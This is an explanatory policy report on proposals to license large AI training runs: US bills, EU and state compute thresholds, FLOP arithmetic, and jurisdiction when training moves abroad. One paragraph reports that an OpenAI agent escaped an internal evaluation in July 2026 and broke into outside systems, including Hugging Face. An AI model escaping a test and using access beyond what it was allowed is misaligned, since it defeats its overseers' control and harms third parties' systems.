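# Licensing large AI training runs: whom national rules bind, and whether training would move abroad

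## What is a licence to train a large AI model, and who has proposed one?

A licence to train a large AI model is official permission that a developer must obtain before it starts the computation that produces the model. Firms in aviation, banking and medicine already need a regulator's consent before they act, whereas most businesses only face penalties afterwards. Since 2023 company executives, researchers and legislators, many of them in the United States, have proposed licensing for AI, but they use the word for quite different schemes. Some would let a regulator stop a model from being built, while others would apply only when the developer wants to sell it. By early December 2026 several bills on federal licensing or oversight were before the US Congress, and none had passed.

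A government can refuse a licence only where it has power over the people involved, the place where training happens or the sale of the model, and a developer unhappy with the decision may look for a country that doesn't require a licence. How serious that problem is depends first on what the licence is for.

### Training runs, compute and FLOP

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights begin as random values. In a training run, computers put data such as text, code and images through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Later stages adjust the same weights by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Training requires an enormous amount of machinery,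 but the result is a file that can be copied with very little.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into this, and people in the field also use the word for the chips that do it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: roughly, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate and measures how fast a chip works. Suppose a chip sustains 10^15 FLOP/s. Ten thousand such chips working for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, perform

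10^15 × 10^4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Twenty thousand chips would reach the same total in 50 days. Most proposals for training licences use total training compute to decide who needs one. The amount above which legal duties begin is called a compute threshold.

The result of that multiplication does not depend on where the training takes place. The chips can be in one building or several, the developer can own them or rent them from a cloud company, and an engineer in one country can start and supervise a run in another.

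Developers usually use a finished model internally before releasing it to customers. They test it, and often have it write code or help build the next model. A government that wants to control a model can therefore intervene during training, internal use or release.

### Five instruments

Proposals for AI oversight draw on five legal instruments, which apply at different moments and differ in what they can stop.

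| Instrument | What the law requires | When it applies | What it can stop by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer informs an authority about a training run, a model or an incident | Before or after the event, as the law provides | Nothing; the authority learns of it |
| Registration | The developer, model or data centre appears on an official list, and the entry stays current | Usually before the activity, then continuously | Activity by anyone who is not on the list, whether safe or unsafe |
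| Certification | An authorised body finds that a developer, model or country meets a standard | After an assessment, at any stage | Nothing, unless another rule makes the certificate a condition |
| Training licence | An authority gives permission for a covered training run | Before training starts | The run, and with it the model |
| Release licence | An authority gives permission to offer a finished model to others | After training, before release | Sale or publication, but not training or internal use |

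With either kind of licence, the developer has to wait for the authority's answer. Several American bills would instead let an official halt something already under way, so the developer can proceed unless somebody objects in time. A review with a deadline falls between these two approaches. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

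The difference between the two licences matters most for whether training would move abroad. A training licence works only if the state controls the data centre, company or staff involved. A release licence works if the state controls the market, because a developer that wants customers there needs the licence wherever it trained the model. A country with many wealthy customers and hardly any data centres could run a release licence quite effectively, but it would have little use for a training licence unless its own companies were training models.

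A release licence is therefore probably the easier instrument for jurisdiction, but it applies only when a company wants to release a model. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. One of the two models behind the agent was an internal prototype, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had not offered that prototype to anyone, so a release licence would not have covered it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has the same gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it covers only systems that a company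 offers to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses those definitions alongside the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

### Where the idea came from

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. Later that month Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. In July Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the standard academic version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and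 some means of enforcing compliance, such as licensing.

Legislators soon proposed licensing the release of models instead of their training. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest current capability. A developer would notify the government before training such a model and would need a licence before releasing it. The same group introduced a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

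According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, but the federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worries about overregulation. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws milder than licensing, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the categories in the table, these laws are closest to notification.

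OpenAI published a federal blueprint in June 2026 that included a checkpoint tied to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the checkpoint binds only as far as the agency behind it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the staff and tools to keep up with each new model. CAISI is a testing body in the US Commerce Department. The same objection applies to every AI licence, since an understaffed regulator delays all developers if the licence is strict and approves models without adequate review if it has to meet a deadline.

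### The federal review of new models

The US government already reviews some models before release, on terms it has not made public. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let officials examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. MeriTalk reported that the order expressly rules out using the framework as authority for compulsory licences, preclearance or permits. In July the White House sent a draft of the framework to the leading companies for comment.

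Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless called the result a "de facto" licensing system. As of 13 October the administration had not published the framework, and Conner wrote that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether a developer that takes part may also share its models with foreign governments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, took a similar view in December, describing a bill that requires approval before release as a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

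Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the text of the order, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without a published framework. Other developers could still feel pressure to submit to a voluntary review, since they will have seen the administration put two of Anthropic's models under export controls earlier in the summer and then lift the controls. Whatever its legal force, the review concerns the release of models, and nothing in the order or its critics' accounts suggests that a developer needs anyone's consent to start training.

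The administration has since added other measures, but none of them is a licence. In September the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as using internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A White House body, the SI Force, later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

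### Three bills in Congress

At the start of December, the debate centred on three bills. Hashim and colleagues, who write for the AI policy newsletter Transformer and clearly favour strong legislation, report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones, and that none would displace stronger state laws. The bills differ on when the government would exercise control.

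Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Schiff announced it on 3 December as a set of guardrails on frontier development, in a statement that Targeted News Service carried. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The Act would not require permission to train a model or, according to Hashim and colleagues, to use one internally.

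The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in a model's development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, but had not formally introduced the bill. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before they were deployed, whether internally or externally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft therefore controls release and sets conditions on internal use.

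It also affects training. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI could presumably use this clause to cap the size of a training run without licensing it. CAISI could also insist on meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues read as allowing a ban on fully automated AI research.

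The sponsors describe the draft as a set of minimum requirements that states may add to, with civil penalties and what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest weakness. The delay would also give developers time to adapt, for example by arranging for compute elsewhere.

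The FRONTIER Act has the longest history and the least demanding requirements. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Under that draft, CAISI would license auditors, called independent verification organisations, and frontier developers would have to retain one, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July. It would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Whether a company is covered would depend on how much it spends on AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, so the bill would regulate the firm more than any single training run.

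On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. The original would have barred states from adding new obligations in the areas it covers. Politico reported that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not signed on. Hashim and colleagues find the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

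Under FRONTIER, a developer needs no permission to train a model, use it internally or release it. The bill as introduced does let the Commerce Secretary halt or limit AI development at a company whose conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could stop a training run, but only after someone had noticed the danger.

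The bills also differ on who should do the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations, while SAFE involves government staff. Gottheimer has argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

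### Proposals that reach training

So none of the three bills would create a training licence in the strict sense. Some other proposals come closer but have less legislative backing.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, and would let the government block models that independent testing finds unsafe. He also suggested that a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The assessment requirement would amount to a training licence if officials could refuse to accept an assessment, but only to notification if filing one were enough. Amodei, whose company such a law would bind, rejects a full pause, partly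 on the ground that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. This is similar to the worry that training would move abroad, but it concerns foreign rivals rather than companies that leave.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further, with a bill that would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies themselves. Her framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would require every AI company to have a public charter, renewable every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or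 more would need theirs from Congress, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". A scheme that licenses firms depends on that definition more than on any other.

California may act before the federal government does. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that include independent testing through all stages of training, and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A developer can leave California without leaving the United States, so relocation is a bigger problem for a state rule than for a national one.

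Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to press for safety rules, but the president has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its overview *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), says this makes the scope and timing of any statute uncertain, despite bipartisan interest.

### A licence in one country, chips in another

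Schiff argued in October that voluntary safeguards fail because of "too much of a collective action problem that confronts the whole industry globally", as MeriTalk reported in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Any of these national laws would solve that problem only among the companies it binds, and other companies can rent the compute they need. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against one such arrangement, in which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres outside China. Those developers wanted hardware that American export controls denied them and were not trying to escape a licence at home, but the same contracts could be used to avoid one.

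Suppose country A requires a training licence, and a company there expects to be refused one. It rents ten thousand chips from a cloud provider in country B, and its engineers run the training there from A and download the weights. If A's law covers only training on A's territory, the company has arguably broken no rule. If the law covers A's companies wherever they train, the company needs a licence, but officials in A have to find out about a run on machines they cannot inspect, and an unconnected firm in B can still train the same model without A's permission. If A requires a licence only to release a model, it can keep the model off its own market, but the company can still use it internally and sell it in B.

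## How does a compute threshold decide which runs are covered?

A developer calculates how many operations a training run will take and compares the total with the threshold in the law. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, but it has become harder to say which operations should count.

### Why regulators count compute

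Regulators worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is one of the few things a developer knows in advance. Before a months-long run, the developer has to reserve chips and electricity and decide how large the model will be and how much data it will process, and those decisions largely determine the compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should therefore estimate compute before they start pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data.

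*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main academic case for using compute to decide which runs are covered. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers put more compute into pre-training. Lower error tends to go with greater ability. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms. Outsiders can check compute use because a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code.

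Large runs are also difficult to hide. A hundred thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used for their 2024 and 2025 models, draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for this work, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. A government can therefore start with a short list of buildings and suppliers to find out who could carry out a very large run. It has no comparable way to find everyone who has a useful dataset or a better algorithm.

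### Two ways to calculate it

The first method uses the design of the model. Developers cut text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and a model processes its training data token by token. For the standard kind of language model, total compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much calculation, which adds four more operations.

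Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, P should be the number of parameters used for each token, because using the total would make the result much too high.

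The second method uses the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L,

where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, U is utilisation (the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice) and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The Commission uses a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for an H100. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform

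10^5 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

A cluster that performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. It passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the third day. If utilisation falls to 30%, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 39 days.

The two methods draw on different records. The developer's engineers know the parameter and token counts, while the hardware figures also appear in cloud invoices and data-centre logs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators require both methods, because a large gap between the results would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

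### Which operations belong in the total

Neither formula specifies which compute to count. The EU AI Act refers to cumulative compute, which the European Commission generally interprets as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, later training, and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, including data it discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only its staff learned from, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers.

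Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler don't think such measurement details are critical, because the largest runs have been growing about fourfold every year and soon far exceed the threshold. That is reasonable for a duty to notify, which a developer can fulfil late with little harm. The estimate would matter more for a training licence, because a developer near the threshold would have to know before starting whether it needed permission.

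### What the existing thresholds require

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the federal government about planned and current training; report on the security of the weights and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
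| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Meet safety and transparency rules; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
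| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million, or a model distilled from one that meets both tests | Meet safety and reporting rules | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The descriptions of the two state laws come from *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath. New York has amended its Act since the governor signed it, so the definition that takes effect in January may differ from the one in the table.

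None of these rules is a training licence. The EU's comes closest in timing, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which it will often know before training begins. But the developer can train without waiting for an answer. Passing the threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It must supply the evidence and carry out its duties until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

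Other American laws and bills attach stricter consequences to compute thresholds, but still don't restrict training itself. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, that forbids certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that a 2025 Senate bill would require developers of systems above 10^26 FLOP to take part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate would also bar deployment of a system whose developer had not complied. Congress could make any of these thresholds the trigger for a training licence by changing the duty attached to it, without changing how compute is counted.

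### How many models are above each line

The research organisation Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Its list ends around the middle of 2025, so the number must now be higher. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Another eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI thought 22 further models were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule them out.

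Most companies no longer publish the figures needed for the formulas, so Epoch AI often estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When its researchers tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider can therefore say with some confidence that a model is far above a threshold, but can seldom tell whether a model close to the threshold is above or below it.

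The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has risen quickly. At the end of 2024 there were about 20, and none was known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

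The choice of threshold also affects how many of the models above it are foreign. Seven of the 33 models came from companies based outside the United States: four from China, two from France's Mistral and one from Saudi Arabia's Aramco. Both models with estimates above 10^26 were American. In mid-2025, an American licence at 10^26 would therefore have applied almost entirely to domestic companies, while at 10^25 a fifth of the known models above the threshold would have been foreign. The higher threshold keeps this advantage only while foreign developers stay below it. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year goes from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months.

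### How well compute tracks danger

A compute threshold can cover harmless models, because some of them take a lot of compute to train. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines mention a chess program trained with ten times that amount, which the rules don't cover because it can only play chess. Critics worry more that a threshold will miss dangerous models. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn conclude that compute thresholds will always cover some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones.

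Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They think the precautions for each model should then depend on evaluations of the finished model. No other measure they consider is both closer to risk and available early enough, because capability can't be tested until a model exists and the number of users is unknown before release.

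This is a good defence of the laws in the table, where crossing the threshold mostly leads to paperwork and testing. It is a weaker defence of a training licence, because an official who must decide before training has no finished model to evaluate, so the second stage of the filter is missing. Forecasts from smaller models can partly make up for this. But Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any particular task, and a licensing authority would care about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Heim and Koessler allow precautions that begin at the threshold, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A licence that let training start but required the developer to stop for tests at intervals would fit that condition better than a single decision before training.

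Better algorithms pose a different problem because they let developers get the same ability from less compute, so the models just below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover more and smaller developers, including some whose models are of a kind society has already adapted to. Erben and colleagues would instead use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day, without trying to follow a fixed level of ability. This works if the worry is that the newest models may do something unexpected, but not if the worry is one specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability will eventually cost little to train.

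### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Scaling laws describe pre-training, which used to account for nearly all training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore later training, since it usually added about 1% and rarely more than 14%. Reasoning models have since raised that share through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and completed tasks. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on such later stages. The EU's cumulative count includes these stages. A rule limited to pre-training would miss them, and would miss more compute each year if their share keeps growing.

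Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", and the student picks up much of the parent's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for reuse of this kind cutting the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. The European count includes the compute that the parent uses to produce private training data for the student, but not the compute used to train the parent. So a company could train a very large parent in a country with no threshold, never offer it in Europe, and sell Europeans a student that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The Commission could still designate the student for its capabilities, but only if it knew about them. New York's definition, as signed, closes this gap by covering the student regardless of its own compute.

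Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it calculate for longer during inference, the running of a finished model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 on suitable tasks, while staying below every threshold in the table for general-purpose models. The developer pays for the extra calculation with every answer, so this is an expensive way to serve millions of customers. It is more practical for a company that wants a few very good answers, for instance to help with its own research, and release rules don't cover that internal use.

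Pistillo and Villalobos would close these gaps by adjusting the compute count separately for each technique. Erben and colleagues are sceptical that lawmakers can keep up, because every definition gives developers a reason to favour methods that it leaves out. Developers might also stop training before they reach the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that this would produce under-trained models with more errors and biases. The usual reply is that less training also makes a model less capable, so the law would still have reduced the danger, and a developer competing at the frontier would probably lose more from having a weaker model than from complying with any of the present rules. A licence that took a year to obtain would make staying below the threshold more attractive.

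### Keeping the number current

The EU has been slow to update its threshold. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise it and so ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 the same year. The Commission can make the change without new legislation, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). California's law, by contrast, requires a state agency to assess the definition by 1 January 2027.

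Another solution is to let the threshold move automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok-3's, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the models for which Epoch AI has figures would have exceeded it. The drawback for licensing is that a developer's need for permission would depend on how much compute its competitors had used and whether they had disclosed it.

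### Counting money instead

Because of these difficulties, some newer American proposals set a threshold in dollars, either alongside a count of operations or instead of one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud computing prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine those prices.

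If an hour on an H100 costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours yield about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls between the European and Californian thresholds. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. If the price halves, $100 million buys twice as much computation, and the equivalent compute threshold rises to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A cost test therefore adjusts as computing gets cheaper without any official having to act, but each fall in price also exempts some models that it used to cover. The test may also count more of the work, because the bill refers to the computing power used in "developed" systems, which arguably includes experiments and abandoned runs that the Commission's method leaves out.

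The bill's second condition is that the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model during its first months on the market, because it would have no revenue from the previous year, unless officials treated it as a new version of an older product. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could perhaps address the problem then.

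Anthropic would look at the company more broadly. It has given members of Congress a draft bill that builds on a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers developers of very large models that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The research-budget test can cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. This proposal isn't a licence either, since the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a severe and near-term risk.

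Tests based on company size avoid most of the disputes about distillation and inference, because a firm that spends a billion dollars on research is covered however it trains its models. But they can miss a small company that distils a strong model from someone else's outputs, since it may have neither the revenue nor the research budget to be covered. The AI Kill Switch Act also exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so a powerful model that its developer gives away could be exempt.

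### Which test is harder to avoid by moving the run

A run's compute total is the same wherever the run takes place. The cost test in the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't depend on location either, because it applies American cloud prices to all computing power, so cheap electricity or a foreign subsidy doesn't lower the calculated cost. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, instead defined covered data centres by a computing capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A developer can avoid a duty that falls on the data centre by using one abroad.

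Under the other tests, moving a run abroad helps a developer mainly by hiding the evidence. The logs and electricity bills are in a foreign data centre, and officials at home may have to rely on the developer's own figure for the total computing power. The cost test has the same problem, because the cost can't be calculated without knowing how much computing power the run used. Revenue and research spending, however, leave records at home. A company that trains abroad and still sells to American customers has accounts, investors and tax returns in the United States, and its group accounts would normally include foreign cloud bills as research costs. Counting affiliates, as the AI Kill Switch Act does for revenue, also stops a company from avoiding the test by putting the income in a subsidiary.

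Both new proposals lose some of this advantage because they require a large model as well as a large company. Even a rich developer can conceal a foreign run and claim not to have a large model. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to this because it relies on research spending. A training licence would probably work best if spending determined which companies must declare all their large runs, at home and abroad, and compute determined which of those runs need permission. Moving only the run abroad would then be a poor way for an established developer to avoid the rules. This arrangement would not cover a company that moved its headquarters and staff along with the chips, or a foreign laboratory that had never had any of them in the country.

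## Whom does the law bind when the company, the computers and the users are in different countries?

A legislature can make a law depend on where training happens, which country the developer belongs to, where the developer supplies the model or where the model does harm. For a company that trains and sells in its home country, all four tests place it under the same government's law. If the company moves only its training run abroad, it still needs a licence from that government unless the law depends only on where training happens.

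### Four connections a law can use

Territory is the oldest basis of jurisdiction. A state governs what happens inside its borders, including what foreigners do there. If a Californian company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre, Norway can require a licence for the run, whoever owns the chips. A rule based on where training happens is easy to justify, but a developer can avoid it by training somewhere else.

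States also govern their own citizens and companies abroad. A company usually has the nationality of the country where it registered, although some laws look at where its head office is or who controls it. An American nationality rule covers the run in Norway if the Californian company trains the model itself. If a Norwegian subsidiary does the training, the rule covers the run only if Congress extended it to foreign companies under American control.

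A market rule applies to anyone who supplies a product in the territory, and it can set conditions on how the supplier made the product abroad. American officials, for example, inspect drug factories in India and can turn away medicines from a factory that refuses inspection. A release licence could likewise require a developer to show how it trained and tested a model before offering it to customers.

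Some laws apply to foreign conduct because of its effects at home. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court allowed American antitrust claims against London reinsurers, whose agreements were lawful in Britain but had allegedly restricted the insurance available in the United States. A state could punish a foreign developer on this basis if the developer's model had attacked its hospitals. Domestic effects are a poor basis for requiring a training licence, because before training there is only a risk of harm. If a risk were enough, every state could require every developer in the world to get its permission.

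### Making a rule and enforcing it

The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may apply its law to many things outside its borders, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American inspectors therefore can't enter the Norwegian data centre unless Norway agrees, even if American law plainly covers the run. A regulator also can't count on foreign courts to collect its fines, since courts in Britain and the United States, among others, generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

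The state can then act only against people and property within its borders. A Californian company that trains in Norway still has executives, bank accounts and customers in the United States, and a court there can fine it or order it to stop. A foreign laboratory may have none of these in the country. The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026), on possible copyright claims in Britain, describes a similar obstacle for private lawsuits. Developers are attractive defendants because they have assets to pay a judgment, but suing one based outside the UK raises a significant jurisdictional problem.

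Most governments have to deal with foreign developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. Each has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers by law to evaluate their models. They also discuss the view of Anton Leicht, a critic of this kind of regulation, that European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. If he is right, a regulator with the legal power to exclude a model might still decide not to because local businesses depend on it.

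### When an American statute covers conduct abroad

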